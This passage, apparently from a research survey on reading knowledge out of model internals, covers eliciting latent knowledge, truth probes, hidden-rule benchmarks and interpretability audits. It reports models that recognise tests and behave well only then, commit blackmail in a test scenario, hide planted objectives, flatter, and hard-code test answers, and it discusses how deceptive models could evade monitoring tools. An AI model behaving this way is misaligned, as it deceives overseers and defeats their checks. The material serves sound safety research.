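An extraction method is only worth using if it finds something that questioning the model would miss. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each version had learned to answer yes or no according to a hidden decision tree, a set of branching conditions over ten labelled fields. A tree about buying a car, for example, might check the price first and the colour second. The researchers generated the trees at random, with one to four fields in each.

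One group of models also learned to explain its true rule, another learned to explain a false rule, and the rest were not trained to explain any rule. An agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The percentages below are averages over all tree sizes.

| What the agent received besides ten decisions | Model gives no explanation | Model explains truthfully | Model explains a false rule |
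|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each field contributed to a decision. It was the best internal method in all three groups, but the model's own explanation was better when it was true. The logit lens, SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. An AI research agent then ran 78 experiments over about 25 hours to improve relevance patching, but gained only one or two percentage points.

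Relevance patching was much better at showing the agent which fields mattered than how the model combined them. For models without explanations whose trees used four fields, it raised the agent's $F_1$ for naming the right fields from 34% to 57%. Accuracy rose only from 57% to 61%, and guessing would give roughly 50%.

### A test for knowledge that nobody has

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that an AI that outperforms human tools in a scientific field probably represents something about the world that people do not know. A test for microscope AI would have to imitate that situation, which puts four conditions on the planted regularity:

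1. It is absent from human text. Otherwise a describing model could recognise a familiar idea and supply the rest from memory.
2. The model learns it in pretraining from scattered evidence, without a special round of training that might leave a trace.
3. The analysts do not know it, so they cannot search for a structure they already expect.
4. It connects to the model's other knowledge by several steps, so that naming one concept does not give away the whole rule.

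| Test | Absent from human text | Learned in pretraining | Unknown to the analysts | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled programs | No | No | Yes, for the agents | About two parts per circuit |
| Board-game models | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Synthetic activations | Yes, but without meaning | No model involved | Yes, for the SAE | No |
| Secret words and genders | No | No | Yes | No |
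| False facts and odd habits | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Pando | Yes | No | Yes | Up to four conditions |

None of these tests meets all four conditions, so none is the kind of benchmark that Balasubramanian and Feizi called for. Barez and colleagues describe shared benchmarks as an open problem and question whether explanations of a model's mechanism have an objective ground truth. A planted test can partly avoid that question by grading only claims about the regularity, not claims about how the network stores it.

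The alloy laboratory could have a computer generate 20 random relations for an imaginary family of alloys and store them without anyone reading them. Each relation works through a hidden quantity, such as the amount of liquid left late in freezing. Referees simulate millions of castings that obey the relations, leave the hidden quantities out of the records, and scatter the records through the text on which a new language model trains from the start. They also train a twin model without these records. If the first model predicts castings that depend on a relation no better than the twin does, it has not learned that relation, and the referees remove the relation from the answer key. The inspectors never receive the twin, but they receive some decoy models with nothing planted in them, and any planted relation they report in a decoy is a false positive.

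Random relations for an imaginary metal would test whether inspectors can recover what a model learned, but not whether they can tell a true finding from an artefact. The relations may also be unlike anything a network would learn from real data. The referees could instead choose a real discovery, so that the answer is true of the world, and remove every mention of it from the training text while leaving in the measurements that support it. But the inspectors would probably know the discovery already, and the model could learn it from a few mentions the referees missed. Both tests require training a model from scratch, which limits them to fairly small models.

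#### Scoring the connections

The referees should mark the links in each rule as well as its ingredients. Suppose each of the 20 rules has three links. In one of them, bismuth and fast cooling leave thin films of liquid between the grains, the films weaken the boundaries, and the weak boundaries crack. The inspectors' 12 correct claims name the right ingredients but establish only 15 of the 60 links:

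$$\text{recall of rules} = \frac{12}{20} = 60\%, \qquad \text{recall of links} = \frac{15}{60} = 25\%$$

A foundry that knew only that bismuth and fast cooling together are associated with cracks could avoid the combination, but if it also knew about the films, it could keep the bismuth and look for another way to close the films.

A second team with the same time and budget should question the model without looking inside it. Suppose that team finds 10 of the 20 rules, including 8 of the 12 that the inspectors found. Inspection has then added only 4 rules, and questioning has found 2 that the inspectors missed. The result would depend on how well the model can explain itself, so the referees would need, as in Pando, some models that can state their rules and others that cannot.

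## Eliciting latent knowledge by reading internals

Referees who planted a rule in a model can check each claim against an answer key, but inspectors of an ordinary model have no key. They need another reason to believe that a reading reflects what the model learned rather than what they expected to find. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it really knows, is a general form of this difficulty. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described it in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety.

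### The diamond and the camera

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery while a camera films the room. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system evaluates many sequences this way and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and a few might look good only because they let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the lens.

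To predict the video correctly in such a case, the predictor has to take the fake or the picture into account. Its computation therefore contains, somewhere, the information that the diamond is gone, although the video does not show it. Christiano and colleagues consider extracting this information with a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People would train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers correctly where they are not.

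This training could produce a direct translator, which finds the relevant part of the predictor's internal state and puts it into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator looks for the point that holds the diamond and checks whether it lies inside the room. But training could also produce a human simulator, which uses only the predicted video to work out what a person watching it would believe.

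| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes the diamond | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A skilled thief leaves a fake | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

Write s for the predictor's internal state, v(s) for the video it predicts, and H for the answer a person gives after watching. Training looks for the reporter R that disagrees with people least often:

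$$\text{loss}(R) = \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{training cases}} \mathbf{1}\big[R(s) \neq H(v(s))\big]$$

The human simulator computes H(v(s)), so its loss is always zero. The direct translator's loss is the number of training cases that people get wrong. The two reporters tie if people make no mistakes, but if people mislabel 3 cases out of 10,000, the direct translator's loss is 3 and the human simulator's is still zero. More examples of the same kind cannot give the direct translator the lower loss, because people label those by watching the video too.

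Christiano and colleagues try many ways to favour the direct translator and look for a counterexample to each. One way is to penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason. But the translator can be even more complicated. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, suppose that the predictor tracks every cell while people think in terms of larger moving objects. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The rules people use to describe how the objects behave can grow more slowly, so the human simulator is the simpler reporter if the objects are large enough. The penalty is therefore less effective for a model whose concepts are far from ours.

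Another idea is to reward reporters that read the early parts of the computation, before the predictor has computed the video. This can fail if a thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the predictor may not yet have computed whether the thief takes it. A reporter that answers as early as possible can then say "yes" based on what people will believe. Interpretability researchers who read a model's middle layers face the same risk, since a signal that appears before the output may not be about the world.

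Better-informed people might also give better labels, so Christiano and colleagues imagine AI assistants that teach the labellers as much science as they can. They worry that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process of explanation. For example, they think a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does could easily take much more resources to train than a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If so, extracting knowledge in a form people understand could take more resources than training the model that has it.

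### The case for calling them the same problem

Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report* names the core difficulty of ELK as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Microscope AI needs such a map too, which suggests that it is ELK under another name:

1. Learning from a model's internals requires a map from the model's concepts to concepts that people have or can acquire.
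2. Many maps fit any one model, and people have to choose among them.
3. If people choose the map whose readings look right to them, they will favour one that returns their own beliefs.
4. Preventing this is what ELK asks for, so microscope AI works only if someone solves ELK for internals.

Suppose the alloy laboratory uses the general language model that it fine-tuned on casting records. That model was trained on a lot of metallurgy text, so it may represent both "this casting will crack" and "a metallurgist would expect this casting to crack". If the laboratory trains a probe on metallurgists' answers, the probe will pick up the second signal, which fits those answers better, and the laboratory will mistake textbook theory for a discovery.

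Christiano and colleagues discuss interpretability in an appendix. In an easy case, a single neuron might represent whether the diamond is in the room, and people could read it directly. They would still have to rule out that the neuron means "people think there is a diamond", perhaps by examining its connections to other neurons. In hard cases, a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the internals, and interpreters have so much freedom in choosing the function that they may be imposing the structure they find. Researchers would need rules for deciding which interpretation is right. Anyone who could fully specify those rules could also use them to train a reporter, so the report treats the two approaches as "extremely closely related".

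This argument applies well to trained translators, because they are reporters. Activation oracles are trained on questions with known answers and then used on questions whose answers are unknown. Natural language autoencoders start from a language model's guesses, although reconstruction gives a further check. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report on the model's states, but people still have to decide whether this reporter is honest.

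Training can also make an oracle worse at reading activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles trained further on activations from models that conceal a secret word could develop blind spots for particular concepts instead of becoming better specialists. If the laboratory trained an oracle on its own castings and the oracle reported nothing about bismuth, the reason might be the oracle's training rather than a lack of information about bismuth in the alloy model.

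### Where the two problems differ

The argument fails at its third step if people can rely on something other than their own judgement. Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition find units without human answers. People still have to name the units, but they can return to a unit and test whether its name fits.

The laboratory also knows which castings cracked. Suppose that the best theory is right about 1,600 of 2,000 castings. A probe for what happened and a probe for what the theory predicts give the same answers on those 1,600 and disagree on the other 400. On those 400, labels from metallurgists who follow the theory would all match its predictions, while the recorded outcomes would all contradict them. Christiano and colleagues agree that labels based on what really happened would help, but in their vault example there is no sure way to get them, because any check relies on sensors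 that the system's plan might corrupt. They even imagine a system that incapacitates the people sent to look and writes their report for them.

Recorded outcomes provide labels only for quantities that someone recorded. The network might predict cracks from the amount of liquid metal left late in freezing, for which the laboratory has no labels. The laboratory would have to measure that amount in new castings. This is possible for liquid metal, but not for everything a general model might represent.

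The vault is also dangerous because the system searches for plans with good predicted videos, and tampering is one way to get a good video. Microscope AI does not use the model to choose actions, and nobody selected the castings in the laboratory's records to fool an inspector. This protection would disappear if the laboratory searched millions of compositions for the one with the lowest predicted risk, because the search would tend to pick alloys the network is wrong about.

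ELK and microscope AI also require different amounts and kinds of knowledge. A solution to ELK in the report's sense must work however the predictor represents the world, and it must answer the question people ask. With microscope AI, an inspector who cannot find out what the alloy network does with bismuth can move on to boron. But the report covers only "narrow" questions, which people already understand and which have clear answers. In its example, an AI that explains influenza by viruses works for people who believe in miasma (bad air). If ten guests fall ill after a party, a good reporter should say that miasma was present, because the word stands for whatever really causes such clusters. If a poisoner made them ill, it should say that there was no miasma. Narrow ELK does not require the AI to explain viruses.

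For microscope AI, the viruses would be the discovery, so a full solution to narrow ELK would not be enough. Even without a solution to ELK, microscope AI could make discoveries that people confirm by experiment. The two share the step of choosing a map, and the difficulty of that step depends on how people can check the result.

Christiano and colleagues are fairly hopeful that people could interpret a world model once they had it. They imagine aliens giving us the code for a simulation of our universe. Working out the universe's rules from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years, but by running the code and comparing it with the world they know, people might find the right correspondence between the two within a few years. It might "click into place". They do not rely on this, because they want a procedure that would recognise the correct correspondence for any model. A laboratory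 that needs one finding about one model can accept a correspondence that fits unusually well and then test it.

A reporter can become a human simulator even if the model it reads has no motive to manipulate anyone. The predictor in the vault only predicts video, and the misleading answers come from how people trained the reporter. People sometimes defend microscope AI on the ground that the model doesn't take the consequences of being read into account, and so cannot be trying to manipulate its readers. This is plausible for a network that learned only from casting records, since nothing in its training depended on what an inspector later believed. The defence weakens if developers use the readings to choose which models to keep, because that would reward models whose internals look good to inspectors.

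### Probes for truth

Researchers have tested small versions of the problem, mostly by looking for a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, avoided human answers altogether with a method called contrast-consistent search. They write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" ($x^+$) and once with "no" ($x^-$), and collect the model's activations for both. They subtract the average activation of each group, which removes most of the difference due to the words "yes" and "no" themselves. They then train a probe that assigns each version a probability p of being true, and minimise

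$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second rules out the trivial solution of giving both versions 0.5, which satisfies the first term but adds 0.25 to the loss. Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was on average 4% more accurate than asking the models directly. It was half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and it remained accurate when the prompt led the model to give wrong answers.

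Properties other than truth also satisfy this objective. Suppose a prompt asks whether 17 is prime and mentions that Alice thinks it is not. A probe for truth gives "yes" probability 1 and "no" probability 0, so L = 0. A probe for Alice's opinion gives 0 and 1, so L is also 0. Any property that gives a definite yes or no to each question achieves a perfect score if a probe can read it from the activations. What a person would believe is one such property, so the human simulator can also score perfectly.

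This happens in practice. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, cite a demonstration by Farquhar and colleagues in 2023 that contrast-consistent search can label statements by whether a character in the prompt agrees with them. They went on to test a wider range of methods on language models from Meta, with data chosen to be more like hard real problems:

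- They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. They then altered one solution at random, for example by adding extra punctuation or saying that a character agreed with it.
- They used political statements that had both a factual rating and an unrelated political leaning, and asked the methods to find one or the other.
- They trained probes on sequences of computer commands of which 50%, 99% or 100% were harmless, as might happen when nobody knows which examples are malicious.
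- They mixed mathematics with political value judgements, which have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would show less confidence in the latter.

No method did reliably well on any of these challenges. Most found whichever property was most prominent in the model, so they did well at political leaning and badly at factual accuracy, whatever the prompt had asked for. One method was to train a probe on simple number comparisons and apply it to harder problems, which is a small version of training a reporter on easy cases. Combining several probes helped only partly. The completely unsupervised probes also had some help in the experiments. Such a probe finds an axis but does not identify which end means "true", so the researchers chose the end that scored better.

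A new concept in metallurgy is unlikely to be the most prominent concept in a model that has read thousands of textbooks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives an extreme example of this problem. Its method searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. When the researchers tested it on an invented preference for poems containing the word "sun", it did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

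The same paper also gives a reason to do without human labels. Five people judged which of two blog posts a man had written, a task at which pretrained language models are much better than people. The five were right 60% of the time on the test examples and 53.8% on the examples intended for prompting the model. Prompting the model with their labels did not bring out its full ability.

#### Models that answer wrongly on purpose

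The most encouraging evidence comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), in which Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Bob corresponds to the mistaken person in the vault example. A probe that only tracked the model's output would look perfect on ordinary prompts but fail on prompts containing his name.

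Simple linear probes, especially on middle layers, usually gave the right answer even in Bob's prompts. The best probe recovered 89% of the performance gap between the model's answers to Bob and its answers in truthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training. So a model can represent the right answer while giving a different one, and a probe trained on easy questions can often find the right one.

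But the models had already learned to answer correctly when the researchers trained them to make Bob's errors. That may leave the original knowledge in an easily readable form, as it does for some planted secrets. The researchers also had correct answers to train the probe on, and the questions involved only concepts that people understand. The experiment tests whether a model's internal representation of the truth can differ from its output, but not what happens when the people who write the labels are wrong.

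A definition in *MechELK* (2026), a framework for finding latent knowledge, shows how easily the idea can become too weak. A model has latent knowledge of the answer y* to a question if some layer and some linear function φ satisfy

$$\phi(h_{y^*}) > \phi(h_y) \quad \text{for every other answer } y$$

where $h_y$ is the activation when the prompt contains the answer y. For a yes-or-no question, let φ(h) be the product $(h_{y^*} - h_y)\cdot h$. The difference between the two sides is then the squared distance between the activations, which is positive whenever they differ at all. By this standard nearly every model knows the right answer to nearly every such question, and swapping the two answers shows that it also "knows" the wrong one. The definition becomes meaningful only if the same φ has to work for many questions, including some that played no part in choosing it. *MechELK* does add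 a second score, for whether a direction actually causes the model to express the answer.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) is more realistic because it studies Chinese language models that withhold information for reasons unrelated to the experiment. To check its tools, the paper first repeated earlier work on a deception probe in Llama 3.3 70B. The probe separated deceptive from honest role-playing answers with an AUROC of 0.963. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary answers, it caught 86.7% of the deceptive ones. A probe like this could warn the alloy laboratory when a model's statement contradicts what it represents as true, but it would not supply the correct answer or flag errors that the model represents as true.

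### Explanations that nobody has to understand

The Alignment Research Center now works on a different approach to the same goal, one that doesn't require translation into human concepts. It looks for heuristic explanations, which are arguments that predict a system's behavior from its structure using reasonable but unproven assumptions. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the idea with whole numbers. Each number has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value over all the numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion.

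Suppose that someone checks 1,000 numbers and their values add up to 40. Ordinary sampling assumes that the rest are similar, and estimates the average as 40/1,000 = 0.04. The heuristic approach assumes that the two values are equally common and that one number's value says nothing about another's. It expects the unchecked numbers to cancel out, and estimates

$$\frac{40}{2^{30}} \approx 0.00000004$$

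which is much closer to the truth. If the assumptions were wrong, the centre would look for a further argument that explained why. It applies the same rule to networks, so good behaviour on every test so far is no reason to expect it elsewhere. Any such prediction has to come from the weights.

So far the centre has a method that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton also reports that methods using a network's internals beat simple sampling at estimating the chance of rare outputs. Trained models are much harder because training gives them structure that random networks lack.

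If the approach worked on trained models, it could help detect a missing diamond without a reporter. Researchers would first explain why the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond in ordinary cases, namely that a diamond is there. When a new plan also led to a reassuring video, they would check whether the same explanation covered it. A fake would produce the video by another mechanism, so the check would flag it, and nobody would need to find the concept "diamond" inside the network. The centre calls this mechanistic anomaly detection, and admits that nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

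In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, ARC's executive director, describes the programme as two bets. He thinks the first, that everything a trained network does has a good explanation, is very likely true. He thinks the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, is less likely than not. He puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

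Even if this work succeeds, it might not produce a microscope. According to *competing with sampling*, a summary of one of the centre's posts, the explanations it seeks may be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the model itself, because an algorithm, not a person, will use them. The alloy laboratory could learn from such an explanation that the network's predictions will fail for a new family of alloys. That would be valuable, but the laboratory might still have no rule about boron.

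The centre's work also suggests a limit on reading any finished network. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, inspecting them afterwards would be hopeless, so the centre plans to watch structure form during training. Scrambling would rule out a method that works on every possible network, but the laboratory might still be able to read one that nobody has tried to disguise. It could also save copies of its network throughout training in case the early ones are easier to read.

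### Knowledge that no experiment can check

The laboratory can check a claim about boron with trial castings, so a wrong map from the network's concepts wastes only a little metal. Inspectors of a general language model might instead find a rule about which alloys will still be sound after forty years in a power station. They can heat samples to a higher temperature for a few months, but this assumes that the metal ages the same way at both temperatures, and the model's rule may be valuable precisely because some alloys do not. The inspectors would then have to judge the rule partly by how reasonable it sounds, which would favor a map that returned textbook opinion.

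Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest for solutions, describes a proposal that could help. It considers two worlds that look identical on camera, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. A human simulator must give the same answer in both because it has only the video to go on. The laboratory could similarly look for pairs of old power-station parts that existing theory treats as equivalent but where only one part failed. A reading that gives both parts the same forecast may only reflect the theory, but if it tells many such pairs apart, that is some evidence that it reflects the condition of the metal.

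The test has two weaknesses. It can only use alloys that have been in service for decades, and a map that works for them may fail for the new alloys the laboratory wants to know about. The model's training text may also include the accident reports. Unless the laboratory keeps them out, it cannot tell the model's knowledge of how metal ages from memorized records of which parts broke.

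## Whether extraction is harder than safety auditing

A safety audit uses much the same tools as microscope AI, but an auditor checks a model for dangers before a company releases it, while the alloy laboratory inspects one to learn about metal. Companies already use interpretability for some audit work, which provides useful evidence of how the tools perform when a decision depends on them.

One clear success for interpretability was Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on one pair of contrasting prompts to get a direction for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted that direction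 while the model worked, it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues got a similar result with the J-lens, in a scenario that tempts a Claude model to commit blackmail. After they deleted 28 J-lens vectors related to being tested, the model remarked on the test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and committed blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. In both experiments, the change to the activations could also have had side effects that made the model behave worse. Google DeepMind's team calls ruling this out a core difficulty of such work.

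Anthropic's system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and, in June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 apply interpretability to questions that nobody can answer another way, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested but doesn't mention it, or has negative emotions it doesn't express. As Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?*, there are no known right answers to check the findings against, and Anthropic hedges most of them. Models with planted secrets give a clearer measure of how well the tools work.

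### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and others ran the best-known game in 2025. Their model had a hidden objective of getting high scores from its reward model, the program that rates answers during training, and they trained it not to reveal this. Three of the four teams found the objective. Their tools included sparse autoencoders, which helped largely by finding training documents that revealed the objective. The alloy laboratory could not use them this way, because no document states its rule.

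Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the game many times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They made four versions of each, 56 models in all, by combining two ways of planting the behaviour (example conversations or documents) with two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any was right.

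With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. With this tool, a helper model wrote many unfinished texts, the target completed them, and the agent received all the results. Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped most on the easiest group of models, where they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the more effective training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

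Results varied a lot between cases. One version of the model was sceptical of laws to regulate AI, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that don't look inside the model. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and no internal tool helped the agent find that. A third model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed relevant features, about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about code and didn't find the cheating.

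These scores probably overstate how well the tools would do in a real audit. The agent gets ten guesses and isn't penalized for nine wrong ones, and Szablewski and colleagues found that quirks planted during a model's original post-training are often harder to read than those added afterwards. But the agent, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one might have followed up the evidence about programming contests.

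### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested the tools on mistakes and oddities that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B was shown a short random-number function that returned values from 2 to 11, but it usually gave the range as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30. An automated system found thousands of behaviours and tested possible causes in this way, for one or two dollars each.

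The researchers then asked another AI to predict whether a given edit would change a given behaviour. It read the conversation, and in some conditions it could also use sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of two target models, and this held for predictors from three different companies. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. The natural language autoencoders' output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

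Planted secrets are easier to find because they stand out. If "gold" is active in a model's internals and nothing in the conversation concerns gold, an auditor has a strong clue. When the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, its presence in the activations is expected. The test covered only tools that read activations, so methods that examine weights or circuits might do better. Barez and colleagues regard giving agents a real advantage through such tools as an open challenge.

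This weakness matters more for extraction than for auditing. An auditor who sees "the grader is checking this" in a model's internals can investigate further without knowing exactly how that thought affects the answer. The alloy laboratory needs to know how boron, cooling speed and cracking are linked, because that link is the discovery.

### Five differences

| | Extraction | Safety audit |
|---|---|---|
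| Is the target known in advance? | Often not | Partly, because auditors can list the kinds of danger they fear |
| Is one find enough? | Yes, if the aim is a single discovery | Yes for stopping a release, no for declaring a model safe |
| May the model resist? | Unlikely in a narrow scientific model | Yes, and this is a main worry |
| Can people check the answer outside the model? | Often, by experiment | They can usually reproduce a flaw, but not an absence |
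| How much must a person understand? | Enough to use the finding in new cases | Enough to recognise a danger |

The first and last rows give the main reasons to think extraction is harder. People already have names for deception and manipulation and can write thousands of examples of each. Google DeepMind's team found sparse autoencoders useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but concluded that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to build a dataset of examples and study that. Auditors can often take this simpler route, but an extraction team usually has to rely on open-ended discovery.

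Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found a further sign that knowing what to look for helps. They took four case studies in which natural language autoencoders had revealed the cause of a model's behaviour, and gave Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 only a description of the behaviour. For every case, each model named the right cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Auditors may therefore need interpretability mostly to choose between explanations already proposed. People are much less likely to guess a concept that is missing from metallurgy textbooks.

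Extraction also requires recovering whole arguments, while an audit may only have to show that a forbidden factor, such as whether anyone is watching, affects a decision at all. Zhong and colleagues tested models that did not explain their hidden rules. An agent with the best tool for examining the models' internals predicted 97% of decisions correctly when the rule had one condition, 90% with two, 71% with three and 61% with four. A useful metallurgical rule could easily have four conditions.

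Extraction has the advantage in the second and third rows. A laboratory that misses a rule is no worse off, but a company that misses a dangerous mechanism may release a model that contains it. Missed knowledge is also easier to detect, because the extracted rules predict less accurately than the network does. A mechanism that stays dormant until a rare trigger appears leaves no such gap, because the model performs just as well without it. The unusual inputs that testingthewaters recommends for testing explanations might activate such a mechanism, but nobody can try them all.

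A model may also learn to conceal what it knows or does. In AuditBench, training models not to confess made their planted behaviours harder to find, and a capable model could learn concealment without anyone intending it. Nothing comparable would lead the alloy network to hide its rule about boron, but a general language model might hide what it knows. People who wanted to learn from it would then have to overcome that concealment, as auditors do, as well as extract the knowledge.

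### What partial coverage allows

Suppose a tool detects 70% of the relevant units in a model, and that detecting one unit makes it no more or less likely to detect another. A bad goal might leave three signs, any one of which would raise the alarm. An argument might have five steps, and a model might contain ten dangerous mechanisms of one unit each. The chances of detecting at least one sign, all five steps and all ten mechanisms are

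$$1 - 0.3^3 \approx 97\%, \qquad 0.7^5 \approx 17\%, \qquad 0.7^{10} \approx 3\%$$

The second figure is too pessimistic for a laboratory that wants only one discovery. If the network contains ten rules of five steps each, the chance of recovering at least one complete rule is $1-(1-0.7^5)^{10}$, or about 84%.

| Task | What the tool must detect | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alarm about a bad goal | Any one of three signs | 97% |
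| Learn something new | All five steps of any one of ten rules | 84% |
| Follow a particular argument | All five of its steps | 17% |
| Remove every danger | All ten mechanisms | 3% |

The tool would have to detect 99% of units to give a 95% chance of following the argument, and 99.5% to give a 95% chance of finding all ten mechanisms.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because tools tend to miss units for shared reasons, such as rarity. In the extreme case where the tool detects either every relevant unit or none, all four chances become 70%, so the alarm is less reliable than it looked and the other tasks, except learning something new, are easier. Correlated misses also make a clean audit less reassuring. If one model in ten has a bad goal and the tool never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance of a bad goal to 0.3% when misses are independent, but only to about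 3% when the tool misses all the signs together.

Using 70% for both tasks probably makes extraction look easier than it is. Deception is common in human writing, so a dictionary is likely to have an entry for it, while a new concept about alloys may be too rare to get one. The figure is also optimistic for auditing. If the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet covers only about 1% of the model's concepts, as Amodei's guess implies, the chance of detecting at least one of the three signs falls from 97% to 3%.

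### Finding a flaw and showing that there is none

Hubinger, who wrote the 2019 account of microscope AI, set out a "tech tree" of transparency in 2022 that helps to explain the gap between these figures. He distinguishes best-case transparency, which means picking a part of the model and understanding it, from worst-case transparency, which means answering questions about the whole model. With n for a neuron, the two kinds of claim look like this:

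$$\text{CatDetector}(n_{8,10}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exists\, n:\ \text{CatDetector}(n)$$

An inspector can check whether a particular neuron detects cats by studying that neuron. One example proves the broader claim that some neuron in the model detects cats, but disproving it requires ruling out every neuron. Similarly, an auditor can prove that a model contains a dangerous mechanism by finding one, but certifying the model requires ruling out dangerous mechanisms throughout it.

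The easiest level of Hubinger's tree is understanding most of the important parts of a trained model, which he considers mainly a problem of scale. At a higher level, researchers could reliably determine whether a given property, such as knowledge of a certain fact, exists anywhere in a model, as long as the model was not trying to evade them. Doing this for a deceptive model is harder still. Such a model could evade the tools without knowing how they work, by rarely thinking about deception or by deciding to behave well until something very strange happened. Hubinger suspects that the only hope of understanding such a model is to watch its plans form during training.

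Auditors cannot use tools that work only on honest models to establish that a model is honest. Hubinger proposes preventing deception instead of detecting it. Researchers would look for something that a model must develop before it can deceive, and train the model never to develop it. Their tools would have to stay accurate even when training pushed the model to produce reassuring readings.

A more direct route to certification, known as enumerative safety, is to list every feature in a model and check that none is dangerous. An AI system can screen the list so that people need to study only the entries it flags, whereas strong microscope AI requires people to understand whatever they hope to learn from the model. But the list has to be complete, and every method so far leaves an unexplained remainder or relies on descriptions that hold best for strong activations. Harmless features can also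 be dangerous in combination. For example, a feature for passwords and a feature for sending email are both ordinary, but a connection between them could lead the model to email passwords. The auditor would therefore have to check the connections too, and there are far more of them than features.

Hubinger's tree measures how completely researchers can inspect a model, but not how much of the result a person can understand. It therefore captures the difficulty of auditing better than that of extraction. The modest version of microscope AI can work at the tree's lowest level, with a few well-understood parts and an experiment to test the result. The strong version needs something like the worst-case level, because a decision may depend on a consideration stored anywhere in the model. People must also understand what the tools find.

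### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

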